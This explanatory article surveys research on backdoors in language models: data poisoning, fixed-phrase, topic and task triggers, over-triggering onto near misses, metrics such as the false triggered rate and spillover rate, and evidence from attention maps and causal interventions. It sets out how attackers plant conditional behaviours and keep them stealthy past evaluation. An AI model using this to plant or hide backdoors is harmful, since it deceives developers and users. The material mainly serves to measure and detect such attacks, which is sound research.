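# Targeted and indiscriminate backdoors in language models: why a poisoned behaviour fires on the wrong prompts, and what confines it

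## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to be targeted

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and means to appear only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase in the prompt, a topic, a kind of task or a format. The model should do what the attacker wanted when the trigger is present, and otherwise answer as any comparable model would. But many backdoors also appear on prompts where the attacker did not intend them to. This fault is called over-triggering, and a backdoor largely free of it is called targeted.

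Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering some of the examples from which the model learns. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. They then fine-tune it for a particular job by training it further on a far smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good responses. Poisoned examples can enter at either stage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a working backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. These backdoors did not persist through the later training the team tried, so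 the study shows how little data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, but not whether it would survive in a finished product. It also doesn't establish how well the attacker can choose the prompts that trigger the behaviour.

### The capital-city example

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a harmless example of a backdoor by fine-tuning small open models to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in such a question. For example, they ask for the capital of Peru and add that they think it is Quito. The ordinary training examples teach the model to answer "Lima" anyway. For one training example in eight, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the response to agree with the guess, right or wrong. After training, the model corrects wrong guesses in ordinary questions but agrees with the guess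 when the question begins with those two words.

Here "Quartz ledger:" is the trigger, and agreement with the wrong guess is the poisoned behaviour, which Khilar calls the "payload". The target set is the set of prompts on which the attacker wants that behaviour, in this case questions about capitals that open with the phrase and contain a wrong guess. A prompt can contain the trigger and still be outside the target set. For example, a request for a soup recipe that opens with "Quartz ledger:" has no guess to agree with.

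A backdoored model can be described by its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. ASR is the share of target-set prompts on which the poisoned behaviour appears. Khilar measured it on 96 prompts with the phrase and a wrong suggestion, and a working backdoor scored near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly, and it was about 0.88 on another 96 prompts. A stealthy backdoor doesn't change clean accuracy, so the remaining 0.12 should mostly be ordinary error.

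Papers define clean accuracy differently. Souly and colleagues worked in part with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They define clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free outputs in which the switch does not happen. By that definition, a model that answered every question wrong could still score 1.00 if it answered in English.

Khilar's set-up is useful for defining terms but less so as a guide to large systems, because it has one synthetic task, no model above half a billion parameters, and a high poisoning rate of one example in eight.

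### Three kinds of condition

The capital-city trigger is a fixed phrase. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call such triggers syntactic because they depend on particular tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text), whatever the prompt is about. They also test a more elaborate design, in which the backdoor fires only when several keys are all present, scattered over different parts of the prompt.

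A condition can also depend on a prompt's meaning. Suppose the model agreed with the user's wrong guesses when the question was about a South American country, and corrected them otherwise. The prompt wouldn't need to contain any particular word, since a question about "the country where Machu Picchu stands" should work as well as one about Peru. A condition like this, based on a topic or a named entity, is called a semantic trigger. The main example in Das and colleagues is virtual prompt injection, in which a model learns to treat every prompt on the attacker's topic as if it included an extra instruction about the tone of the answer.

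The practical difference is who supplies the trigger. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and also to the input at the moment of use, to insert the trigger. This holds for "Quartz ledger:", because nobody types it by accident. But an attacker whose trigger is a topic doesn't need access to the input, because the ordinary users whose conversations the attacker wants to influence bring the topic up themselves.

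Finally, the condition may be a whole task, with no special phrase or subject. The capital-city model would then agree with wrong guesses on every quiz question but remain accurate when translating or summarising. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with a benchmark in which models learn to insert a chosen entity, such as a particular year or country, into one kind of creative writing. One task is to write a poem from a title. With ten poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, 11 of 12 models exceeded an attack success rate of 70% on that task in their most vulnerable configuration. The average over all models and configurations was 38.8%.

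Sun and colleagues do not class this as a backdoor, because the prompt contains no trigger pattern. On the wider definition the task itself is the trigger, and their formal statement of the attacker's goal fits all three kinds of condition. Let T be the target prompts and B the benign ones, with no prompt in both. Let S(x) equal 1 if the poisoned behaviour appears in the model's output on prompt x, and 0 if it does not. The attacker then wants:

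- the average of S(x) over T to approach 1 (this average is the ASR);
- the average of S(x) over B to approach 0.

The division into T and B is easy when the trigger is a fixed phrase, since a prompt either contains the phrase or doesn't. When the trigger is a topic, the division depends on where the topic's boundary is drawn, such as whether a question about the Inca Empire counts as a question about Peru. The attacker may never have decided this, and the training data may not settle it either.

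### Targeted and indiscriminate as ends of a scale

The words "targeted" and "indiscriminate" are older than language-model backdoors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) classifies attacks on learning systems by several properties, including specificity. It describes specificity as a continuous spectrum, from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a very broad class of them.

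Their attacks on a spam filter include an indiscriminate attack and a targeted one. The filter, SpamBayes, learns from past mail which words indicate spam. In the "dictionary" attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary. After training on them, the filter treats nearly every word in that vocabulary as more indicative of spam, and it blocks legitimate mail of all kinds. In the "focused" attack, the messages contain words that the attacker expects in one particular legitimate email, so that the filter will block that email. The two attacks use the same mechanism and differ only in the choice of words, and an attacker could choose many word lists between these extremes.

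Later work on poisoning mostly treats the two ends as separate categories and gives "indiscriminate" a more specific meaning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) applies it to attacks that change a model's predictions on a good fraction of all data, for instance by raising its test error by ten percentage points. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" interchangeably for attacks that cause a general loss of performance.

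In that sense, an indiscriminate attack on the capital-city model would make it bad at capitals. A model with an indiscriminate backdoor, by contrast, might name every capital correctly when the user offers no guess, but agree with any user who offers a wrong one, even without the phrase that the attacker intended as the trigger.

A backdoor can be more or less targeted. The model might agree with a user's guess only after "Quartz ledger:", or after any opening that contains "ledger", or after any two words and a colon, or whenever the user makes a guess. Each successive condition covers more prompts that the attacker did not choose.

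How targeted a backdoor is depends on how closely the prompts on which the behaviour appears match the prompts the attacker chose, not on the size of the target set. If an attacker picks a whole task, the target set is very large, but the backdoor is well targeted as long as the behaviour keeps to that task. A backdoor triggered by a rare two-word phrase has a tiny target set and can still be badly indiscriminate if the behaviour also appears on prompts without the phrase.

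### Why the boundary matters

Most attackers need secrecy, and over-triggering threatens it in two ways. First, a user who never typed the trigger phrase but is told that the capital of Peru is Quito may complain, and the model's owner may start to look for the cause. Second, the behaviour may turn up in routine testing. In the attack described in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), the backdoor has to pass standard evaluation before anyone can use it, so it fails if the behaviour appears on ordinary test questions. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) similarly says that targeted attacks are harder to detect because general performance holds up.

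Das and colleagues consider a model builder who plants a slant in their own model and then distributes it. They give this attacker four aims: the backdoor should work, the model should keep its benchmark score, the backdoor should resist removal, and removal should be costly if it succeeds. The aims do not include keeping the slant off neighbouring topics. A victim who checks only a general benchmark might well miss some spread, so this attacker can probably tolerate more of it than one who has to get poisoned examples past somebody else's developers.

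The boundary matters to defenders because it determines who gets hurt and how easily the backdoor can be found. An assessment that counts only prompts with the exact trigger will understate the number of people a loose backdoor can reach. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion sequences of that length. Nobody will find the right one by trial and error, so Khilar looks for it in the model's weights instead. If many similar phrases also work, a tester has a better chance of finding one.

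Some developers have a more direct interest because they create conditional behaviour on purpose. In inoculation prompting, a developer precedes training examples with an instruction that explicitly asks for an unwanted trait, hoping the model will tie the trait to the instruction and not display it by default. Such a model has acquired a backdoor even though nobody attacked it. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, points to evidence that prompts merely resembling the instruction can still bring out the trait. When every example has the same instruction, the model has to infer which other prompts meet the condition.

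### An absent trigger and a near miss

Whether the poisoned behaviour appears when the trigger is absent is a separate question from whether it appears when something similar to the trigger is present, though people often take an answer to the first as an answer to both.

A near miss is a prompt outside the target set that resembles the prompts in it. For the capital-city model, prompts with the prefix "Quartz tally:" or "Basalt ledger:" are near misses, since each prefix shares a word with the trigger. Khilar included near misses with correct answers in the training data so that a detection method could not succeed merely by detecting that some prefix was special. The table shows what a perfectly targeted version of the backdoor would do when the user suggests Quito.

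| Opening of the question | Relation to the target set | Answer from a perfectly targeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| "Quartz ledger:" | inside it | Quito |
| "Quartz tally:" | near miss | Lima |
| no prefix | outside it, trigger absent | Lima |

Clean accuracy on ordinary questions covers only the last row. The middle row needs a separate measure, such as the false triggered rate. A spillover rate measures how often the behaviour appears on other tasks.

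The middle row is uncertain because of how attackers train backdoors. The training objective in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* has one term that preserves normal responses on clean examples and another that enforces the attacker's responses on triggered ones. If no clean example carried a prefix, a model that agreed after every two-word prefix would satisfy both terms as well as a model that agreed only after "Quartz ledger:".

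Souly and colleagues measured both clean accuracy and "near-trigger accuracy" in their language-switching experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of outputs that do not switch language after a similar-looking but different trigger. When they trained the model on a short run of batches containing only poisoned examples, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat while clean accuracy did not change. Further training on clean text soon brought near-trigger accuracy back close to 1.0. They found no such loss in runs that mixed poisoned and clean examples.

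Other backdoors are much less precise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests on backdoored versions of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Moving the trigger within the prompt, which leaves the phrase intact, made little difference to the planted behaviour. But the behaviour also kept appearing when the testers used different trigger words, which is a clear case of over-triggering. The paper concludes that the exact form of the trigger matters little in backdoored language models generally. Tests on two models of similar size cannot support so broad a claim, and the precise backdoors in Souly and colleagues count against it.

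In *PoisonForge*, the planted entity appeared in an average of only 0.47% of outputs on benign tasks, which is good evidence that the behaviour did not spread to unrelated work. But Sun and colleagues drew those prompts from separate tasks rather than designing them as near misses, so the figure is weak evidence about requests close to the target, such as one for song lyrics to go with a title.

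## How over-triggering is measured

Researchers measure over-triggering as the fraction of test prompts outside the target set that produce the poisoned behaviour. They choose the prompts and identify the behaviour in different ways, so two papers can report very different figures for equally indiscriminate backdoors.

### The false triggered rate

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, introduced the false triggered rate for text classifiers. In their main example, a model sorts film reviews by sentiment, and the attacker wants every review that contains a fourteen-word trigger sentence to get one chosen label, the target label. A false trigger is a piece of text that resembles the trigger, such as part of that sentence. Let s be a false trigger, and let x + s be a clean review x with s inserted. Then:

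- FTR(s) = the share of clean reviews x, among those whose correct label is not the target label, for which the model gives x + s the target label;
- FTR of the true trigger = the average of FTR(s) over those of its sub-sequences that people would really write.

A sub-sequence is what remains of the trigger after some of its words are deleted. The formula leaves out reviews whose correct label is already the target label, since a normal model would give them that label anyway. Similarly, a test of the capital-city model would leave out questions in which the user's guess is right.

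Strictly speaking, FTR(s) should be measured on reviews that already contain s. Yang and colleagues insert s into reviews instead, because a test set may contain very few such reviews and because each false trigger would otherwise be tested on a different set. This makes the comparison fairer, but it changes the meaning of FTR(s) to the chance of a false activation once s is in the prompt, regardless of how often people write s. A 5% rate for a very common phrase could therefore affect many people, while a 60% rate for a phrase that nobody uses is harmless.

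The average over sub-sequences is also a rough estimate. A fourteen-word sentence has more than 16,000 shorter sub-sequences, and the team used five plausible ones (two of which reorder the words, so they are not strictly sub-sequences). To check the average, they varied the number of false triggers. Three gave an average of 76%, five gave 64% and nine gave 64%. The average therefore stabilised as this list grew, though a different list might give a different average. With five false triggers, the individual rates ranged from 12% to 94%. A tester who wants to know who could set off the backdoor by accident would learn more from the highest rate than from the mean.

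### The spillover rate

The spillover rate in *PoisonForge* involves no trigger-like text. Sun and colleagues run the poisoned model on n prompts from tasks the attacker did not target, and count the outputs that contain the planted entity:

SOR = (S(x₁) + S(x₂) + … + S(xₙ)) / n

SOR uses the same definition of S(x) and estimates the second average in the statement of the attacker's goal. For the capital-city model, a tester would measure FTR on questions that open with "Quartz:" or "Ledger:", and SOR on requests for translations and summaries.

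### One name for different measurements

Later papers kept the name "false triggered rate" (FTR) but changed the definition. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, and defines FTR as the attack success rate on clean input, which contains neither the trigger nor any part of it. The highest FTR it reports is 1.4%, on a news-summarising task.

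Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use the name FTR in a third way in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Their trigger consists of two ordinary words, one that belongs in the prompt's instruction and one that belongs in its input. They report a separate FTR for each of seven test sets, in which one word is missing or the words are in the wrong places.

These measurements also go by other names. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a "false positive rate" on 5,000 general queries, which is close to what Qiu and colleagues measured. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tests part of a trigger phrase, as Yang and colleagues did, but calls the result an attack success rate "with partial trigger".

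| Work | Name of the rate | Prompts on which it is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | false triggered rate | clean text with part of the trigger inserted |
| Qiu and colleagues | false triggered rate | clean prompts, no trigger |
| Huang and colleagues | false triggered rate | one trigger word missing, or words misplaced |
| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | false positive rate | general queries |
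| *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* | attack success rate with partial trigger | text with part of the trigger inserted |
| Sun and colleagues | spillover rate | prompts from other tasks |

The 1.4% from *MEGen* and the 64% from Yang and colleagues don't show that the *MEGen* backdoor was better targeted, because the test prompts in *MEGen* contained nothing resembling the trigger. The film-review backdoor also had almost no effect on prompts of that kind. The poisoned classifier labelled 93.41% of ordinary reviews correctly, against 93.46% for an unpoisoned one.

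### What a small rate amounts to in use

A false rate of half a per cent sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how rare the target prompts are. Let p be the share of all prompts that are in the target set, and f the rate at which the behaviour appears on the others. The share of activations that land on target is then:

p × ASR / (p × ASR + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a model receives one million prompts, of which 0.1% are in the target set, and the ASR is 90%. The 1,000 target prompts produce 900 activations. If f is 0.47%, the average spillover in *PoisonForge*, the other 999,000 prompts produce about 4,695 more. The attacker intended only 16% of these activations. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest averages that Sun and colleagues found for any one model, 0.16% and 1.38%, and with a lower rate of 0.01%.

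| False rate f | Intended activations | Unintended activations | Share on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38% | 900 | 13,786 | 6% |
| 0.47% | 900 | 4,695 | 16% |
| 0.16% | 900 | 1,598 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

This attacker needs a false rate of about 0.09% to get even half the activations on target. Precise targeting is much easier when the target is more common. If 10% of prompts were in the target set, a false rate of 0.47% would put about 96% of activations on target.

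The calculation needs a value for p, which papers on backdoors rarely estimate. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) shows one way to estimate it for single words. To find a trigger that rarely comes up by accident, it counts candidate words in three collections of chat data, including WildChat-1M, which records real users' conversations. A word's frequency depends on the collection, and even that of "is" ranges from 0.85 to 0.96. For a rare word or a topic, the relative difference between two products' users could be far larger.

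### What a result of zero proves

Suppose a tester runs 500 prompts from outside the target set and sees no activations. If the false rate is f and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^500, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.6%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the false rate is below 0.6%, but not that it is zero. With no activations, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts.

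A bound of 0.6% is weak for a rare target. In the example above, a false rate just under 0.6% would mean nearly 6,000 unintended activations for 900 intended ones. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 prompts with no activations. Qiu and colleagues report several rates of 0.00% from about a thousand prompts per task, each of which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

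Very low nonzero rates are uncertain for the same reason. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports some rates of 0.1%, or about five activations in 5,000 queries. A 95% confidence interval around five activations runs from roughly 0.03% to 0.23%, and the formula above gives quite different results for a rare target at the two ends of that range.

The bound also assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts in a test set are often related. The 500 non-target prompts in *PoisonForge* come from 50 tasks, with ten prompts each. If a backdoor always spreads to either a whole task or none of it, the test has only 50 independent observations, and a result of zero would leave an upper bound of 5.8%. The correct upper bound is probably between 0.6% and 5.8%, depending on how similar the responses within a task are. Running each prompt three times, as Sun and colleagues do, reduces noise from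 random sampling but doesn't add new prompts.

### Which prompts to test

A bound applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. If a backdoor fired on 30% of near misses and 0.01% of other prompts, and near misses made up 1% of a million prompts, the near misses would produce 3,000 unintended activations and the other prompts about 100.

A tester who draws 500 prompts from unrelated tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing no activations from this backdoor. With 500 prompts from the model's ordinary traffic, the chance of seeing none is still around 20%, because only about five will be near misses. But if the tester writes 500 near misses, about 150 will set off the behaviour. How targeted the backdoor appears therefore depends heavily on which prompts the tester uses.

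These tests are all valid, but they answer different questions. Tests on ordinary traffic measure the f in the base-rate formula, and so give the number of people affected. Tests on near misses show where the boundary of the condition lies. Combining the two requires an estimate of how common near misses are, which an FTR measured by insertion doesn't include.

For a backdoor tied to a topic, the near misses are prompts on neighbouring topics. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted a slant in a model's answers about a chosen subject, such as the company OpenAI. They used three test sets:

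- 218 general instructions covering 29 skills;
- 200 "trigger instructions", which call for discussion of the chosen subject;
- 200 "contrast instructions" for each neighbouring subject, which ask for the same kinds of writing as the trigger instructions and differ only in what they are about.

Only the contrast instructions test how well the slant stays confined to its subject. Yan and colleagues rated responses to the general instructions for quality but not for slant, so those ratings could show damage to the model but not spread of the behaviour. The researchers picked the neighbouring subjects in the contrast set by hand, so the set could miss a slant that spread to subjects they did not consider.

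Testing one kind of near miss may not reveal over-triggering on another. One model that Huang and colleagues poisoned classifies the emotion in a message, and the attacker wants it to answer "joy". At a poisoning rate of 1%, it wrongly gave that answer on 0.08% of prompts containing only the instruction word and on 16.73% of prompts containing only the input word. The backdoor worked poorly, with an ASR of just 28%, but a tester who tried only the instruction word would have found almost no over-triggering.

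### Why an unpoisoned control is needed

Unpoisoned models sometimes show the same behaviour that a backdoor is meant to produce. A sentiment classifier mislabels some reviews, and a chatbot criticises some companies, even without an attack. The relevant measure is therefore the rate of the behaviour in the poisoned model minus the rate in an unpoisoned model on the same prompts.

Comparison with an unpoisoned model can change the interpretation of a result. Yang and colleagues built a second film-review backdoor that was meant to be narrower than the first, and its FTR of 8.35% alone suggests moderate over-triggering. But when they inserted three of the false triggers into reviews, an unpoisoned classifier gave the target label to 6.5% of the reviews on average, compared with 8.1% for the narrower backdoor. The difference is under two percentage points, and for one of the three phrases the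 poisoned model's rate was lower than the clean model's.

In the emotion task, the excess disappears. With 3% of its data poisoned, one model had an ASR of 100% and false triggered rates between 0.87% and 2.06% over the seven test sets. The unpoisoned version's false triggered rates were between 2.17% and 2.97%. The ASR needs a control too, since the unpoisoned model answered "joy" on 16.5% of prompts with the full trigger, presumably because many of those messages were joyful.

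The control's training data also matters. Sun and colleagues tested their models before fine-tuning and found no mention of the planted entities on non-target tasks. They concluded that poisoning caused all the spillover they saw later, but the comparison does not quite establish this, because the poisoned models had also trained on 1,000 clean examples. Those examples alone might change how often a model mentions a year or a bird, and in some configurations any year from 1970 to 2025 counted as the planted entity. A control fine-tuned on only the clean examples would have separated the two causes.

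Yan and colleagues trained one of their controls on the same prompts about the chosen subject as the poisoned model, but with normal responses. This control shows the effect of extra training on the subject without the slant. When the subject was OpenAI, the ordinary model gave negative answers to 6% of trigger instructions, the matched control to 4% and the poisoned model to 72%. The choice of control hardly matters when the gap is that wide, but it could change the conclusion for contrast instructions, where any excess of negative answers is likely to be much smaller.

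A control can also show that a test has no room to detect an effect. In the study by Das and colleagues, the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat was already very positive about the chosen topics before any attack, scoring 0.13 on a scale where lower means more positive. After various attacks meant to make it more positive, its average scores lay between 0.11 and 0.15. A tester could mistake the model's usual positivity for a backdoor that had spread everywhere, or miss a real backdoor because the scores barely moved.

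### When the behaviour is not a fixed word

All these rates depend on the tester being able to tell whether the poisoned behaviour is present. A fixed string is simple to search for, but the search can still make mistakes. Sun and colleagues use a pattern search for whole words, which misses "Guatemalan" when the target is "Guatemala", as they acknowledge. It would also count a normal answer that mentions Guatemala in response to a question about Central America.

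A backdoor that makes a model bring up a particular subject is somewhat harder to detect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless test model that answers questions as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales when a trigger is present. Searching for "whale" would find most of these additions but miss a remark that mentions only humpbacks.

Qiu and colleagues score outputs in three stages. They search for keywords, pass the outputs without a match to GPT-4, and then review by hand those in which GPT-4 also finds no activation. A keyword search alone would have undercounted, because in some outputs the model dropped the preset phrase and expressed the planted content freely. But they recheck only the outputs that seem to show no activation, so any output that the keyword search counted by mistake stays in the count.

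A slanted answer may contain no telltale word to search for, because it can be unfair to a company through what it emphasises or leaves out while using the same vocabulary as a fair one. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT label the sentiment towards the subject as positive, neutral or negative. When they read the responses themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without checking outside sources. The choice of threshold also matters. For one of its attacks, *ToxScreen* (2026) uses a judge that reports whether a response carries strong negative sentiment, which would miss a mild slant.

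Another method measures how far an average score moves instead of counting slanted answers. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) does this for models that summarise text. It scores the sentiment of a summary, replaces a random token of the input with the trigger, and scores the new summary. The average stayed at 0.41 for an unattacked model but rose from 0.41 to 0.70 for a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "Mercedes". This method can detect a slant too mild to look suspicious in any single answer. On non-target prompts, however, an average can hide a rare but strong effect. If 1% of the summaries shifted by 0.29, as the "Mercedes" average did, the overall average would move by only 0.003.

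The judge's errors limit how low a rate of over-triggering a tester can measure. Suppose a judge flags 90% of slanted answers and 2% of normal ones. If the slant appears on 0.1% of non-target prompts, the judge will flag about 2.09% of the poisoned model's answers and 2.00% of the control's. A tester would need roughly 400,000 separate prompts for each model to detect that difference reliably.

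## Why part of a trigger phrase is often enough

When a trigger has several words, attackers usually put all of them into every poisoned example, so the training data don't show which words matter. Suppose the trigger in the capital-city model were "Quartz ledger entry". A model that agreed with wrong guesses whenever the prompt contained "ledger" would fit the training data perfectly. So would a model that did this only when the prompt contained both "Quartz" and "entry", or any two of the three words.

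Ignoring word order, a three-word trigger has six incomplete combinations, three single words and three pairs. The data don't determine the response to any of them, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit equally well, and only one gives the normal response to all six. The usual remedy is to add negative examples, which pair an incomplete trigger with a normal response.

Clean data sometimes contain part of a trigger by accident. Ordinary film reviews are full of words like "I" and "movie", so a classifier has good evidence that neither word alone decides the label. The argument that part of a trigger is enough is therefore strongest for words and combinations that rarely occur without the rest of it.

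### A three-word model

A small logistic model makes the argument more exact. It computes a score from the number of trigger words in the prompt and converts the score into the probability of the poisoned behaviour:

score = b + w × (number of trigger words present)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The bias b is the score of a prompt with no trigger words, and the weight w is the amount that each trigger word adds. With a bias of −4 and a weight of 4, the results are:

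| Trigger words present | Score | Probability of the poisoned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +8 | 99.97% |
| 2 | +4 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −4 | 2% |

Training covers only the top and bottom rows, and the model does well on both. The backdoor also fires on nearly every prompt with two of the trigger words and on half of those with only one.

The behaviour is more likely than not when the score is above zero. For the model to fire only on the full trigger, two words must leave the score below zero and three must raise it above:

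2w < −b < 3w

If each word in a three-word trigger has a weight of 4, the bias would have to lie between −12 and −8 for the backdoor to fire only on the full trigger. But any bias between −12 and 0 separates the full trigger from no trigger at all, so only a third of the biases that fit the training data give the rule the attacker wants. For a trigger of n words the fraction is 1/n, which makes long triggers seem especially prone to firing on fragments.

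Training often leads to small weights, which makes part of a trigger more likely to activate the backdoor than if the bias were picked at random from this range. Suppose the model must reach at least +4 on the full trigger and at most −4 on clean prompts. A weight of 8/3 and a bias of −4 are enough, but two words then activate the backdoor 79% of the time. Pushing two-word prompts down to −4 as well takes a weight of 8, which is three times as large, and a bias of −20.

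The weights don't have to be equal either. Weights of 12, 0 and 0 give the same scores on the training data as 4, 4 and 4, but with the first set, one word is enough to trigger the backdoor and the other two have no effect. The attacker can't tell from the attack success rate which set of weights the model has learned.

### Fragments of a fourteen-word sentence

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2021 on BERT, a language model much smaller than today's chat models. Their film-review backdoor used a natural sentence as its trigger, since filters that look for improbable text easily catch a single rare word. They inserted the sentence into a tenth of the reviews that did not have the target label, and changed the labels. They then tested fragments on reviews from the film site IMDB:

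| Inserted text | Poisoned model | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| full sentence (14 words) | 95.97% | 6.21% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41% | 6.90% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65% | 6.70% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59% | 5.77% |

Two of these fragments trigger the backdoor almost as well as the whole sentence, and people really write both in reviews. The weakest fragment is the longest of the three, so a fragment's length doesn't reliably predict whether it will work.

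Two other fragments in the study open with "My friends have watched this movie", and together with two from the table they allow a rough test of the logistic model. If each part of the sentence adds a fixed amount to the score, a change of ending should have the same effect after either opening. A rate p corresponds to a score of ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives:

| Opening | ending "last weekend" | ending "at a nearby cinema" |
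|---|---|---|
| "I have watched this movie" | 92.65% (score +2.5) | 39.59% (score −0.4) |
| "My friends have watched this movie" | 80.31% (score +1.4) | 12.31% (score −2.0) |

Changing the ending lowers the score by 3.0 in the top row and 3.4 in the bottom row, which is close to what simple addition predicts. The conversion is approximate because each review starts from a different score, and four rates from one model are not much evidence.

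The parts of a trigger phrase that matter also vary between models. Yang and colleagues planted similar backdoors in classifiers for Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews, using trigger sentences that both end in "with my friends last weekend". In the Amazon model, "I have bought it last weekend" triggered the backdoor 99.89% of the time, compared with 45.21% for "I have bought it with my friends". In the Yelp model, "I have tried this place last weekend" triggered it only 48.94% of the time, compared with 84.57% for the version ending in "with my friends". This difference would be expected if the training data do not determine how much each part of the trigger contributes, though the reviews and the rest of the trigger sentences also differ.

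Yang and colleagues used a ten-word trigger to backdoor a toxic-tweet classifier, and the trigger's first four words, "Here are my thoughts", activated the backdoor 99.42% of the time. This contradicts their claim, in a footnote, that the remaining words cannot activate the backdoor once more than half of the trigger is gone.

### What attention maps can show

Yang and colleagues looked at BERT's attention weights to find out why fragments work. BERT is a transformer, like most current language models. At each layer of a transformer, each token's state is updated with information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. BERT adds a special token at the start of the text, and the classifier uses only that token's final state. The team averaged this token's attention weights over the last layer's twelve heads, which are attention units that work in parallel.

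Inserting the trigger sentence made no noticeable difference to the attention pattern in the unpoisoned model, but in the poisoned model nearly all the attention went to that sentence. When the team inserted only "I have watched this movie with my friends", those words together still received a large share of the attention. The team suggests that the backdoor fires when enough trigger words are present to pass a threshold, which is essentially the logistic model.

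The maps are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. They show where the last layer takes information from, but not what the information is or what the model would do without it. By that layer, each token's state already contains information from the rest of the text. The fragment in the map worked 94% of the time. A map of the fragment that worked 12% of the time would have been a better test, because it would count against the explanation if that fragment received just as much attention.

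An attention map also can't identify which words a backdoor needs. In the narrower backdoor that Yang and colleagues built, the trigger was "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" appearing in the same text. When all three were present, attention concentrated on "friends" alone. Someone reading the map would conclude that "friends" was enough, but removing either of the other words stopped the backdoor from firing.

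Low attention can also be misleading. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer with one fixed sentence when the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger completely determined the output, even though it received almost no attention from the prompt's other words in the middle layers.

Researchers get stronger evidence by changing something inside the model and observing the result. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) did this with Gaperon-8B. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French. The team ran the model once with the trigger and once with random noise in its place. They then copied one component's activity from the first run into the second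 and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

No single attention head in the early layers restored more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together restored 20 to 25%. A non-attention block in the last layer restored about 62%. Early-layer attention was highest on the later tokens of the trigger, but Kulumba and colleagues report that the backdoor needs all three words.

Their explanation is that different heads assemble the individual words and the contributions then add up. Addition ignores order, which would explain why the backdoor mostly does too. It worked 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Completely reversing the words reduced success to 69.8%, which simple addition doesn't explain. A backdoor can therefore require every word of its trigger and still fire when it shouldn't, on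 the same words in a different order.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the internal activity of the same family of models into many separate features. Some features in the attention output detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French, and activating them rarely caused it. These features are not attention weights, but the result is a good reason to doubt that whatever activates when a trigger is present must be producing the behaviour.

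### A trigger that needed more of its words

Fragments do not always work. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* reports experiments on FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, using the trigger "tell me seriously" at the end of a review. The attacker wants the model to call negative reviews positive. The researchers fine-tuned the model on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and tested it on both SST-2 and the much longer IMDB reviews:

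| Test reviews | Full trigger | "seriously" alone | Unpoisoned model, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.23% | 20.94% | 9.87% |
| IMDB | 72.94% | 15.93% | 6.67% |

After subtracting the unpoisoned model's rate, the single word keeps about 12% of the full trigger's effect on SST-2 and 14% on IMDB. The absolute drop is smaller on IMDB only because the full trigger was already weaker on reviews unlike those in the training data.

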